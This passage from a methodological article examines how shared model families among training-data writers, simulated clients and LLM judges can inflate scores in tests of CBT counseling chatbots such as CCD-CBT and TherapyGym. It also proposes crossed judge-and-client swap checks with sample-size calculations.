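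A judge that favors its student's answers isn't necessarily wrong, because the answers may be good. To check, Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared. One answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4's family, such as Vicuna. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student when people had preferred the other model, and how often it chose the other model when people had preferred the student. The first rate was 17.8 percentage points higher, which is the study's best evidence that leakage makes judges less accurate. Paraphrasing the answers didn't narrow the gap (it was 18.7 points), so style may explain less than the rewriting experiment suggests.

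None of these experiments involved counseling. The effect was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for open-ended tasks such as writing. Counseling is also open-ended, so the effect probably occurs there too.

### Filtering by the score the test will use

Developers often have a model score the training dialogues and discard those with low scores. If the test later uses the same scale and a similar judge, the training data has been selected partly to fit that judge's biases. For example, if the judge gives extra points when a counselor ends a message with praise, more such dialogues will pass the filter, the counselor model will learn to praise, and it will get those extra points in the test.

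How much this can matter depends on how many dialogues the filter removes. If their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, discarding the lowest share $p$ raises the average score of the rest by

$$\Delta=\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z_p)}{1-p}$$

where $z_p$ is the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean and $\phi(z_p)$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. Discarding 2 percent raises the average by only 0.05 standard deviations. Discarding 27 percent raises it by 0.45, which is 0.23 points if the standard deviation is half a point on the CTRS.

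Only part of this increase is undeserved. If half of the variation in the judge's scores reflects real quality and half reflects its consistent preferences, about half of the increase is real. The trained model will also reproduce only some of the increase. Measuring the effect would require training one model on the filtered dialogues and another on a random selection of the same size, then having both the filtering judge and human raters score them. The studies in this section did not do this, so we can only guess at the size of the effect, though the arithmetic implies that it exists.

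For CCD-CBT, the filter probably made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues had a language model score each dialogue on the same six CTRS items that they later used in the test, and discarded those averaging below 4 out of 6. About 98 percent passed, so the filter couldn't select for much, even though its overlap with the test looks suspicious in a description of the method.

### Whether a related client is easier to counsel

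A simulated client might respond more readily to a counselor whose phrasing resembles that of its own model family. If a GPT counselor writes, "What would you say to a friend in your position?", a GPT client may be especially likely to respond with a small breakthrough, because GPT's training makes that a likely way to continue the scene. The session would then look successful to a judge from any model family. Most fidelity checks missed this kind of favoritism when researchers deliberately built it into simulated clients.

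This is plausible, but the evidence outside therapy gives it little support. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants that watch what a person does on a phone and offer help. GPT-5-mini played the phone's owner and accepted 78.2 percent of the offers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70.2 percent of those from GPT-5. Claude also made fewer offers, so its offers may simply have been better. The assistants ranked the same when other models played the owner.

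In the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, a GPT-4o agent succeeded about as often with a GPT-4o customer as with a Claude Sonnet 3.7 customer. But its success rate varied less with the GPT-4o customer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of 3.3. The researchers suggest that a closer match between the two models may make results more stable. If so, a simulated client from the chatbot's own model family could make a test look more precise than it is, even without raising the average score.

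In counseling, the closest evidence comes from Kiuchi and colleagues, who used Claude 3 Opus to play every client. Experts gave nearly the same overall ratings to a Claude counselor and a GPT counselor that had the same structured prompt. With only six sessions per counselor, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for Claude.

| Route | What researchers have shown | What remains conjecture |
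|---|---|---|
| Training data passes on a style that the judge likes | Large effects for some pairs of models on general questions | How large the effect is in counseling |
| A filter selects for the test judge's tastes | The arithmetic, if the filter removes enough dialogues | How much the trained model inherits |
| A related client responds more readily | No clear case in the tests described above | Whether it happens in counseling at all |

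### How CCD-CBT was trained and tested

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 dialogues. GPT-4o had filled in the client profiles and played every part, including the control agent, which builds the therapist's working diagram and chooses the therapist's next strategy. Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, the method that produced the most leakage in Li and colleagues' experiments, so Qwen could easily have learned GPT-4o's style.

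The test of CCD-CBT used 150 sessions, pairing each of 50 new profiles with three client attitudes. GPT-4o-mini played the client and also judged the sessions, and CCD-CBT had the highest or joint-highest score on all six CTRS items.

GPT-4o-mini also scored samples from three sets of training dialogues, including those used to train CCD-CBT's two closest rivals, Camel and SoulChat2.0. The table gives the average over the six items.

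| Training dialogues | Score for the dialogues | Model trained on them | Score for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | 4.66 | Camel | 4.51 |
| PsyDTCorpus | 4.87 | SoulChat2.0 | 4.63 |
| CCDChat | 4.97 | CCD-CBT | 4.69 |

The order is the same in both columns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to quality, since better dialogues should produce a better counselor. Preference leakage would produce the same pattern, because a model that imitates dialogues the judge rates highly will also write replies that it rates highly. Three models are too few to distinguish between the explanations, and both could be true.

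CCD-CBT also had an advantage unrelated to the judge. It learned from sessions with a GPT-4o client built on a Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram, and the test client was built the same way on GPT-4o-mini. Camel and SoulChat2.0 had learned from other clients. The control agent is also meant to reconstruct the same eight parts of the diagram that the client's prompt contains. This is fairer than giving the counselor the client's control signals, as in the Evoke-Sim experiment, because CCD-CBT still had to infer the diagram's contents from the conversation, though a person seeking help doesn't arrive with a completed diagram.

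### What changed when Gemini judged the sessions

Because a GPT judge might favor text from GPT models, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score 150 randomly chosen sessions from CCD-CBT, Camel and SoulChat2.0 on the three CBT-specific skills. In the table, the first number in each cell is GPT-4o-mini's score from the main test and the second is Gemini's. The means in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

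| Skill | Camel | SoulChat2.0 | CCD-CBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided discovery | 4.50 → 4.78 | 4.61 → 4.38 | 4.74 → 4.85 |
| Focus | 4.39 → 5.03 | 4.57 → 4.82 | 4.57 → 5.26 |
| Strategy | 4.16 → 4.90 | 4.22 → 4.48 | 4.36 → 5.34 |
| Mean | 4.35 → 4.90 | 4.47 → 4.56 | 4.56 → 5.15 |

CCD-CBT stayed in first place with an unrelated judge, and its lead over the runner-up grew from 0.09 to 0.25 points. If GPT-4o-mini's bias toward GPT-like text had created the lead, changing the judge should have reduced it. It is therefore less likely that CCD-CBT came first only because of GPT-4o-mini's scoring bias.

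The lead grew on average but fell from 0.13 to 0.07 for guided discovery. Most of the larger average lead came from strategy, where Gemini scored CCD-CBT 0.44 points above Camel. CCD-CBT has a control agent that plans its strategy, so a real advantage there would make sense.

The runners-up changed places when the judge changed. SoulChat2.0 scored 0.12 points higher than Camel with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.34 lower with Gemini. This swing of 0.46 points is about five times CCD-CBT's original lead. A developer choosing between the two would have chosen differently depending on the judge, and the study doesn't show which judge was right.

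Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores and don't make clear whether Gemini scored 150 sessions in total or 150 per system. If session scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 95 percent margin for a difference between two systems is about 0.14 points with 150 sessions each and 0.24 with 50 each. On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini's lead of 0.09 could be due to chance. Gemini's lead of 0.25 would be well outside the margin with 150 sessions per system, but only just outside it with 50. Comparing the systems profile by profile could narrow these margins, but that requires the individual session scores.

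### Why the check doesn't prove the researchers' claim

Liu and colleagues say the check proves that CCD-CBT's gains are "architecturally driven rather than an artifact of evaluator bias." The check gives some support to the claim that the judge didn't create the gains, but it doesn't test whether the system's design did.

All three systems in the check were trained on dialogues written by GPT models. If GPT-4o-mini gives every such system an extra 0.3 points, the extra points cancel when the systems are compared, and CCD-CBT keeps its lead. This makes the ranking among the three more trustworthy, but the check can't show whether GPT-4o-mini favors systems trained on GPT-written text. Testing that would require adding a system trained on dialogues written by people or by another model family.

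Changing the judge also leaves the conversations and the home advantage unchanged. GPT-4o-mini still played the clients, so if they responded unusually well to CCD-CBT, Gemini's scores still included that benefit.

*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) replaced the models in several roles, while Liu and colleagues replaced only the judge. It studied simulated users in general and did not test a counselor. Its main experiments used Gemini models. The researchers had GPT-5.6 rescore how well the simulated users followed their instructions. Separately, they had one Qwen model relabel the training data and trained another to simulate users. Their method still had the smallest variance in accumulated simulation error after five turns, at 0.11 with Qwen and 0.05 with Gemini.

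The claim about architecture has a separate problem, which is that training raised the scores more than the control agent did. Liu and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of their system. GPT-4o-mini gave the untrained Qwen model an average of 4.26 on the three CBT skills. Training it on the GPT-4o dialogues raised this by 0.18 points to 4.44, and adding the control agent's diagram raised it by another 0.11 to 4.56.

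The larger gain came from training, the step most open to preference leakage. The researchers could also credit that gain to their three-agent design, since it produced the training dialogues. To show that, they would have to train the same model on dialogues that GPT-4o wrote without the design. Gemini scored only the complete system. If it had also scored the two simpler versions, the results would have shown whether the gain from training shrinks with an unrelated judge.

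The check also left out the changes in emotion on the PANAS, which are the basis for the claim that CCD-CBT makes clients feel better. GPT-4o-mini estimated these too, and it estimated the client's mood before the session from the diagram alone. Clients with the same diagram should therefore start at the same level whichever counselor they meet, so the comparison between counselors depends almost entirely on how GPT-4o-mini reads the transcripts, which another judge should have checked.

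Liu and colleagues' own table shows that CCD-CBT reduced negative emotions by 0.96 points among clients with a negative attitude, less than PsyChat (1.84) and Camel (1.52), yet they say it reduced them more than every rival. The published prompt for the estimate before the session also lists only eight of the ten negative emotions, while the prompt for the estimate afterwards lists all ten. If the researchers simply added up the ratings, the later total would include at least two extra points, and every counselor would appear to reduce negative emotions less than it did. This wouldn't change the ranking, but it would make the size of the changes meaningless.

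Finally, the human ratings don't cover the trained system. Two licensed CBT practitioners compared 50 dialogues from each of the three training sets and preferred CCDChat on helpfulness, coherence, empathy and guidance. This is useful evidence that GPT-4o wrote good training dialogues. But the 7-billion-parameter model trained on them may counsel less well than GPT-4o, which played the therapist in those dialogues. It would have been more useful for the practitioners to rate 50 of the test sessions instead, because those show how the trained model counsels.

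CCD-CBT probably does better than Camel and SoulChat2.0 at CBT skills, as these judges score them, when the client is a GPT model built on a diagram. Its lead over the other three rivals, its scores for general counseling skills and its effect on emotions still depend on GPT-4o-mini alone.

### When a judge prefers the other side

A shared model family is less of a problem when the result goes against the expected bias. Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, collected 86 German email counseling conversations written by counselors, in some cases with trained students playing the clients. To test whether the conversations were useful for training, they fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.2 on the counselors' 342 messages. People had written all of these messages, so the training data could not carry over a language model's style.

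The researchers then took 124 set-aside conversations between counselors and real clients. At points where the counselor was about to reply, they collected three candidate replies: the counselor's own, one from the fine-tuned model, and one from the original Mistral model with a detailed counseling prompt. Mistral Medium 3.5 compared the replies in pairs, in both orders and without labels showing their source, for a total of 1,950 judgments.

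| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Human counselor against fine-tuned Mistral | 68% |
| Human counselor against original Mistral | 77% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral against original Mistral | 57% |

A Mistral judge might be expected to favor replies from Mistral models, yet it usually chose the human counselor. The observed preference can be written as

$$\text{observed preference}=\text{real preference}+\text{bias}$$

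If the bias favors Mistral, it lowers the human counselor's win rate. An unbiased judge would then have chosen the human more than 68 percent of the time, so the bias can't have created the human's advantage. With CCD-CBT, the expected bias is in the same direction as the result, so the real advantage could be smaller than observed, or zero.

The comparison between the two Mistral models may contain a second result of this kind. Steigerwald and colleagues assume that the judge would favor both equally because they share a base. But the original model's replies should be closer to the judge's style, since fine-tuning moved the other model toward the style of human counselors. If the judge favors familiar writing, the original model should have had an advantage, yet it scored lower.

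This reasoning works only if the tester knows the direction of the bias, which is doubtful here for two reasons. Judges don't always favor their own family, as the mixed results in the previous section show. The instructions also pushed the judge toward the human counselor. The judge had to consider whether each reply sounded like a trained professional or like ChatGPT, with Markdown lists and stock phrases of comfort counting as signs of ChatGPT. If two replies were about equally good, it had to choose the one that sounded more like a trained colleague. A judge following these instructions could prefer the counselor's reply for sounding human, even if the model's reply would have helped the client just as much.

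The result is therefore good evidence that family preference wasn't strong enough to put Mistral's replies first, but weaker evidence that the human replies were better counseling, because no professional counselors rated them. Repeating the comparison with neutral instructions would help separate the two. A second measure, which doesn't use the judge's instructions, compares the overall distribution of replies to assess resemblance, not quality. On this measure, where 1 means indistinguishable, the fine-tuned model was much closer to human counselors than the original model was, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.21. Comparing one half of the human replies with the other gave 0.82.

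### Who filled each role in six studies

The table shows which models six studies used for each role. A reader can check any published test by filling in the same columns and looking for a model family that appears in more than one.

| Study | Wrote the training data | Counselor or clinician tested | Played the client or patient | Judged the results | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
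| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with a partial check by Gemini 3 Flash | Training dialogues |
| *DiaCBT* | GPT-4o-mini, with human editing | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Test dialogues |
| *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) | Models not accessed through an outside company | The generated dialogues themselves | The models that wrote the dialogues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Clinicians helped write the criteria |
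| Kiuchi and colleagues | No training | GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Test sessions |
| Ansari and colleagues | No training | Eight models from four families | Mistral Small 3.1 | The same eight models | Physicians' review of answers unfinished |
| Steigerwald and colleagues | Human counselors and role-players | Original and fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.2 | Real clients, in existing conversations | Mistral Medium 3.5 | No ratings of the replies |

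*Roleplaying with Structure* used different models to write and judge its therapy dialogues because of a privacy rule. The researchers generated the dialogues from client questionnaires, which they couldn't send to outside companies, so commercial models couldn't write the dialogues. They could judge them, because the judges weren't given the questionnaires. Two of the four judges are GPT models, so that family's scoring tendencies count twice in the panel's average.

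*DiaCBT* has about as much overlap as CCD-CBT, with GPT models in all three roles. Its description of the client is also inconsistent: GPT-4o in most places, but GPT-4o-mini in the settings. Its human check is more relevant, though, because three annotators compared the trained model's test dialogues with those of two rivals on 140 cases. They preferred the trained model to Camel by 88 cases to 34 and to PsyChat by 106 to 24, with the rest tied.

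That supports the GPT judge's choice of winner, but it supports the rest of the ranking less well. GPT-4o gave PsyChat a higher total CTRS score than Camel (27.75 against 27.01), whereas the annotators preferred the winner by a larger margin over PsyChat than over Camel, which suggests that they thought Camel was better than PsyChat. They also preferred Camel to the winner on relevance, by 89 to 51.

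## Designing a cross-model check

A cross-model check repeats a test after replacing the simulated client, the judge or the data writer with a model from another family. Liu and colleagues replaced only the judge in their check of CCD-CBT. A fuller check replaces one role at a time, starting with the cheapest to replace, to find out which replacement changes the result.

### The order of the swaps

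The tester should first list which model filled each role: data writer, filter, base model, simulated client and judge. A rule against overlap does little good without this list. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a test of chatbots in longer conversations, requires the simulated user, the judge and the chatbot under test to come from different families. But a Gemini model is both the simulated user and the main judge, and two of the 17 chatbots under test are Gemini models. The researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a second opinion, and it is also one of the 17.

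The next step is to choose an outside model family, one unrelated to every system under test in both base model and training data. In the leakage experiments by Li and colleagues, a judge still favored student models when the model that wrote their training data had learned from the judge's answers. An open-weight model trained on GPT output is therefore a poor choice for testing a counselor trained on GPT dialogues. Developers don't always disclose such links, so the tester may have to settle for a family with no known connection.

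The outside model also has to be able to tell a good session from a bad one. If it can't, it will shrink every difference between the counselors' scores, which looks just like the removal of a bias. The tester can first try the model on sessions with planted faults, such as the ones where Marta agrees with everything.

The swaps then go in this order:

1. **Replace the judge and rescore the stored transcripts.** This tests whether the original judge favored a style that the counselor learned from its training data, including any preferences that a filter passed on.
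2. **Replace the client and run new sessions.** This tests whether the counselor did better because the client was a related model, or resembled the clients in its training data.
3. **Retrain the counselor on dialogues from another family.** This tests whether the result depends on who wrote the training data.

The first two are cheap. Figures in *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), a system for training and testing therapy chatbots, put the cost of judging a ten-message session at about 3 cents. In the PatientHub demonstration by Sabour and colleagues, simulating the client in a 15-turn session cost 5 to 15 cents. The table applies these prices to two counselors and 150 profiles.

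| Swap | What it needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 300 stored transcripts | $10 |
| Client | 300 new sessions, scored by both judges | $35 to $65, plus the counselors' replies |
| Data writer | New dialogues, a training run and new sessions | Hundreds of dollars or more |

Longer sessions cost more to judge, but money is still a poor reason to stop after the first swap. Retraining is more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a small counselor model cost about $700, including $576 for the judge that scored its practice sessions. A counselor that learns from written dialogues would instead need a new set of dialogues. At the PatientHub prices, the client's lines alone would cost $225 to $675 for 4,500 dialogues, the size of CCD-CBT's training set.

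If the tester can retrain the counselor, the new version should have the same base model, client profiles and training method as the old one, so that only the model that wrote the training dialogues differs. If the judge's family matters, each version should score higher with a judge from the same family as the model that wrote its training dialogues. A neutral comparison of the two versions requires a judge from a third family, because each of the first two has written training dialogues for one of them.

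### Why leads can be compared when scores can't

Let $Y(s,c,j)$ be the mean score of counselor *s* over all the profiles when model *c* plays the client and model *j* is the judge. A simple way to break it down is

$$Y(s,c,j)=q_s+e_c+t_j+u_{sc}+v_{sj}$$

Here $q_s$ is the counselor's quality, $e_c$ is how easy the client is for every counselor, and $t_j$ is how lenient the judge is toward every counselor. The pairing-specific terms are $u_{sc}$, anything extra the counselor gains with this client, and $v_{sj}$, anything extra it gains from this judge.

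Changing the judge changes $t_j$, so a counselor's score can change a lot without any favoritism. Huang and colleagues had three judges score the same 30 sessions by an untrained counselor. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 0.19, DeepSeek-R1 gave it 0.31 and o3-mini gave it 0.44. Changing the simulated client can also shift the score. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns against comparing scores across simulated users, because assistants score higher with cooperative users than with one that withholds information.

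The lead of system A over system H avoids this problem:

$$D(c,j)=Y(A,c,j)-Y(H,c,j)=(q_A-q_H)+(u_{Ac}-u_{Hc})+(v_{Aj}-v_{Hj})$$

Comparing the chatbots' scores cancels out the client's general easiness and the judge's general leniency, leaving the real difference in quality plus any special advantage. CTRS judges can be lenient toward every chatbot, unlike the pairwise judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues.

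Leads are still an imperfect measure because one judge may use a narrower part of the scale than another. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), two judges scored five simulated users from 0 to 5 and ranked them in the same order. The Qwen-based judge's averages ranged from 0.86 to 2.87, while the Llama-based judge's ranged from 1.61 to 2.25. Every gap between adjacent ranks was smaller with the Llama-based judge, which suggests a compressed scale more than a bias against the winner.

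A tester can check for compression by adding a deliberately weak counselor, such as one that lectures Marta. If the new judge shrinks A's lead over H and H's lead over the weak counselor by the same proportion, it is probably just using a narrower range of scores.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. System A was trained on dialogues written by family A, and system H was trained on transcripts of human counselors. Family C is the outside family. The tester runs both systems with a client from each family and has a judge from each family score every session. This is a crossed design, so each system is tested with every combination of client and judge.

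| Client | Judge | System A's score | System H's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Family A | 4.50 | 4.10 | 0.40 |
| Family A | Family C | 3.85 | 3.60 | 0.25 |
| Family C | Family A | 4.10 | 3.90 | 0.20 |
| Family C | Family C | 3.40 | 3.35 | 0.05 |

When the tester replaces only the judge, system A's score falls by 0.65 points. H's score also falls, by 0.50, because the new judge is stricter with both systems. The judge's family therefore accounts for only the 0.15-point difference in A's lead. Replacing only the client cuts the lead from 0.40 to 0.20, so the client accounts for 0.20. Together they account for 0.35 of the original 0.40.

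A tester who replaced only the judge would have reported that A still won by 0.25 (second row), which is five times its lead when both the client and the judge come from the outside family.

The two effects add up exactly here, but they don't have to. The tester can check with

$$I=D(A,A)-D(A,C)-D(C,A)+D(C,C)$$

where the first letter in each bracket is the client's family and the second is the judge's. In this example *I* is zero. If the last lead had been 0.15 instead of 0.05, *I* would be 0.10, and the judge would account for 0.15 points with client A but only 0.05 with client C. This could happen if client A prompted the counselor to use the phrases that judge A likes. The fourth combination therefore has to be run, because the other three don't determine it.

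*MindEval* comes closest to this design among the therapy tests described here. Pombal and colleagues normally use a Claude client and a Claude judge. They also changed one role at a time, using GPT-5 as the client, then GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The 12 chatbots they tested form 66 pairs. The published agreement figures imply that the new client reversed the order of nine pairs, the GPT-5 judge reversed six and the Gemini judge reversed nine. Changing the client affected the ranking about as much as changing the judge.

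The replacement judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 12 chatbots being ranked. GPT-5's rank improved by an average of 1.58 places when it was the judge, while Gemini's rank worsened by 0.36 places when it was the judge. A judge from outside that group would have made both results easier to interpret.

### How many profiles the check needs

The tester should calculate the change in the lead separately for each profile. Some profiles are hard for every counselor, and comparing each profile with itself removes that variation. If the changes have a standard deviation *s* over *N* profiles, the standard error of the average change is

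$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Its last two columns give the chance that the 95 percent confidence interval will exclude zero if the effects are as large as those in the worked example.

| Profiles | Standard error | 95% margin | Chance of detecting the judge's 0.15 | Chance of detecting the client's 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.085 | ±0.17 | 42% | 65% |
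| 150 | 0.049 | ±0.10 | 86% | 98% |

The check has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 points with 50 profiles, or 0.14 points with 150. A check with 50 profiles that finds no significant change is therefore weak evidence that the judge is fair. If the observed change is 0.05 points, for example, the true change could be from −0.12 to 0.22.

Neither sample is large enough to confirm A's final lead of 0.05. Confirming it would take about 1,130 profiles if the leads themselves also have a standard deviation of 0.6. With 150 profiles, the tester should report that the two systems are too close to tell apart when the client and judge come from other model families.

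The right standard deviation has to come from a pilot, and it will probably be larger for a client swap than for a judge swap. A new judge reads the same transcripts, so the randomness of the conversations cancels. A new client needs new conversations, and each profile's change then depends on four different sessions. If chance alone moves a session's score by a standard deviation of 0.3, the four together contribute

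$$\sqrt{4\times0.3^2}=0.6$$

Running each session three times and averaging would cut this to 0.35. If more good profiles are available, the money is better spent on those, because they also reduce the variation between profiles. Fifty profiles with three sessions each still count as 50 profiles.

A medical benchmark shows how easily this randomness can look like favoritism. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models question simulated patients, order tests and make a diagnosis. It compared eight models on 50 cases, using different judges to score stored consultations and different models to play the patient in new ones. GPT-6 Astra came first when GPT-5.4-mini played the patient, but two Claude models tied for first when Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

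That looks like a home advantage, but Fang and colleagues point out that chance differences between the new consultations could also have changed the ranking. Their other results support this caution, because the leader could change even when the patient's model family stayed the same. With GPT-5.4-mini as both patient and judge, Claude Opus 5 beat Astra by 34 to 28 percent in another 50-case experiment, and by 29.4 to 24.3 percent over all 333 cases.

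The tester should therefore also run the original client a second time. If A's lead changes as much between those two runs as it does between clients from different model families, the check has found no effect of family.

### Changing the model without changing the client's design

Swapping the simulated client's language model tests the effect of a shared model family only if everything else about the client stays the same. *TurnFlow* (2026), which tests whether assistants can follow what a user needs over several turns, swapped the model inside its simulated user on 100 scenarios. It kept the scenarios, the judge and the fixed rules that decide what the user does next. The table shows the share of scenarios each assistant passed.

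| Developer of the model inside the user | OpenAI's assistant | Google's assistant | DeepSeek's assistant | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 38% | 31% | 34% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 36% | 30% | 33% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 34% | 29% | 33% | 44% |

Anthropic's assistant won every time, although no Anthropic model played the user. In the table, each of the other three assistants did better relative to its competitors when a model from its own family played the user, but only by 0.3 percentage points for OpenAI and Google and 0.7 for DeepSeek. These differences are far too small to distinguish from chance with 100 scenarios.

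This is some of the best evidence so far that using a simulated client from the chatbot's own model family need not raise the chatbot's scores much. However, the fixed rules left the model little room to respond more favorably to a chatbot from the same family. A client like Evoke-Sim may limit this bias in a similar way, while one that runs on a single prompt leaves more room for it.

Switching to another simulator is a different kind of test, because it also changes the client's instructions, rules and style. Hoang and colleagues concluded that the choice of framework affects how human-like the client is more than model size does. The profiles may also need converting. PatientHub can do this automatically, and its judge found no contradictions in 43 of 50 converted profiles, but even small changes make the two clients harder to compare. Testing with another framework is also worth doing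 because it shows whether a result depends on the client's design, but it can't replace a change of model family.

Checking that different models make equally realistic clients is not enough. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic as patients and found that their messages were about equally similar to those of human users. The researchers then chose GPT-4o as the patient because it was cheaper, and also used it as the judge. Similar realism on average doesn't show that a GPT chatbot would have the same lead over other chatbots with a Claude patient.

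### TherapyGym's check

TherapyGym trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as a counselor. The model held sessions with a client played by Google's Gemma3-4B, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the sessions on nine CTRS skills, with a penalty for safety failures. Reinforcement learning then made replies from the higher-scoring sessions more likely.

This counselor could still learn Claude's preferences from Claude's scores, even though no model wrote training dialogues for it. The counselor could also learn tricks that work only on the Gemma client. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes the same risk for assistants that train with a single simulated user.

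Huang and colleagues tested both possibilities by comparing the trained counselor with the untrained one. To check the judge, they had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 score 60 stored transcripts that Claude had also scored, 30 from each counselor. To check the simulated client, they ran new sessions with two other simulators, Consistent MI and SimPatient, and had Claude judge them. Each counselor had 20 ten-message sessions with each simulator, for a total of 80.

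Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, where 1 corresponds to the top CTRS score of 6. The judge comparison covers the nine skills used in training, and the client comparison covers all 11. The fourth row comes from a separate comparison on profiles set aside from training. Huang and colleagues don't name the client used there, so that row is only an approximate baseline for the two below it.

| Comparison | Skills | Untrained | Trained | Lead |
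|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as judge | 9 | 0.190 | 0.591 | 0.401 |
| o3-mini as judge | 9 | 0.436 | 0.763 | 0.328 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 9 | 0.311 | 0.790 | 0.479 |
| Profiles set aside from training | 11 | 0.203 | 0.611 | 0.408 |
| Consistent MI as client | 11 | 0.193 | 0.585 | 0.392 |
| SimPatient as client | 11 | 0.161 | 0.620 | 0.459 |

The trained counselor led by at least 0.328 in every comparison, or about 2 points on the CTRS. The lead Claude gave it was almost exactly the average of the other two judges' leads, but should have been the largest if the counselor had mainly learned to write responses that Claude scores highly. The lead from o3-mini may be smaller partly because its scores had little room to rise, since it gave even the untrained counselor 0.91 for interpersonal effectiveness.

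Two more results support the conclusion that training helped. Guided discovery, which wasn't part of the training scores, rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with Consistent MI and from 0.04 to 0.73 with SimPatient. An outside clinician who didn't know which counselor was which rated ten sessions from each and scored the trained one 0.50 higher.

The size of the lead is less certain. With SimPatient, the published standard deviations imply a 95 percent margin of about ±0.07 for the lead, so 20 sessions per counselor were plenty to show a lead. But if the leads with two clients each have that margin, the difference between them has a margin of about ±0.10, or 0.6 CTRS points. The check could therefore have missed an inflation of half a point, which is more than the lead in the worked example.

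It is also unclear whether the client's model family changed, because Huang and colleagues don't say which models they ran inside Consistent MI and SimPatient. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues ran the original Consistent MI on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025). SimPatient, from *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), originally ran on GPT-4o. If Huang and colleagues kept those models, the client's family changed from Google's to OpenAI's. If they put Gemma3-4B inside the new frameworks, only the design changed.

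The two simulators differ in design. Consistent MI moves the client through stages of readiness to change and chooses the type of each reply partly from patterns in human counseling sessions. SimPatient plays people with alcohol problems and updates four ratings after every message, such as the client's confidence in resisting a drink. Both were built for motivational interviewing, while the counselor was trained for CBT. The trained counselor's success with them is good evidence that it hadn't just memorized how to handle one type of client, but it can't show whether a shared model family inflated the scores.

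The untrained counselor was also a weak baseline. Its prompt was only two sentences long, and it scored zero for setting an agenda with both new clients. On profiles held out from training, an optimized prompt alone raised the same model's score from 0.203 to 0.470. The trained counselor led that version by only 0.141, about a third of its lead over the original. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether this smaller lead holds with a different client, which a developer needs to know to decide whether training is worth $700.

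*MIMESIS* (2026) provides a better example for this part of the check. It trained assistants in three ways and tested each with nine simulated users that were not used in training. The three ranked in the same order with every user. A counseling developer could likewise run the client swap on the closest competitors and the weakest baseline.

### What else can change the lead

A smaller lead with the outside client doesn't prove that the original client was biased. The new client may be harder to counsel, which lowers both systems' scores, but subtracting one score from the other removes the drop they share. System A may also be good with talkative clients and poor with guarded ones, in which case a more guarded client will reduce its lead even if the original client was unbiased.

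For Marta, the tester can compare sessions in which the two clients disclosed about the same amount. Retraining the chatbot gives a stronger control. If the version trained on family A's dialogues does better with client A, and the version trained on family C's with client C, one client being more difficult would not easily explain both results.

A newer judge creates a similar problem. If judge C is two years newer than judge A, it may detect faults that judge A missed, and the family A chatbot's lead may shrink because the scoring has improved. The tester should choose judges of similar age and ability, or add a recent judge from family A. If both recent judges give the smaller lead, the original judge's age is a more likely explanation for the larger lead than its family.

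Checking only whether the same system wins is a mistake, because its lead may shrink under a different judge. In *Controllable User Simulation*, a Gemini judge gave simulated users 0.96 for matching their assigned personas, compared with 0.89 for the human reference. GPT-5.6 also scored the simulated users higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.82. The researchers treat this as confirmation, but the gap fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

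*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses an intentionally severe second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and checks only whether the signs and rankings stay the same. This is a sensible test of direction, but it can miss a large change in the size of a lead. System A would have passed it in the worked example because it won in all four rows, even though most of its lead disappeared with the outside client and judge. A fair report would give A's lead over H as 0.40 points with the related client and judge, and 0.05 with the outside ones (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15, based on 150 profiles and a standard deviation of 0.6).

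High agreement over a long list of systems can hide the same problem. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three judges from different companies score 20 models' replies to mental health questions. The judges' rankings were nearly identical, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.92. Without ties, a correlation of 0.92 still means that two judges disagree about the order of about 8 of the 190 pairs of models. The best models were statistically tied, so the disagreements could easily be about the models a developer would be choosing between.

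## What agreement between model families cannot show, and how to use human ratings

If judges from three companies score the sessions with Marta and the other clients, and all put the same counselor first, one family's preference is unlikely to have decided the result. But the judges could all be making the same mistake, such as rewarding a counselor who hands Marta a tidy list of other explanations. In the experiment by Kiuchi and colleagues, four judges from three companies all scored counseling sessions more than a point higher than the experts did.

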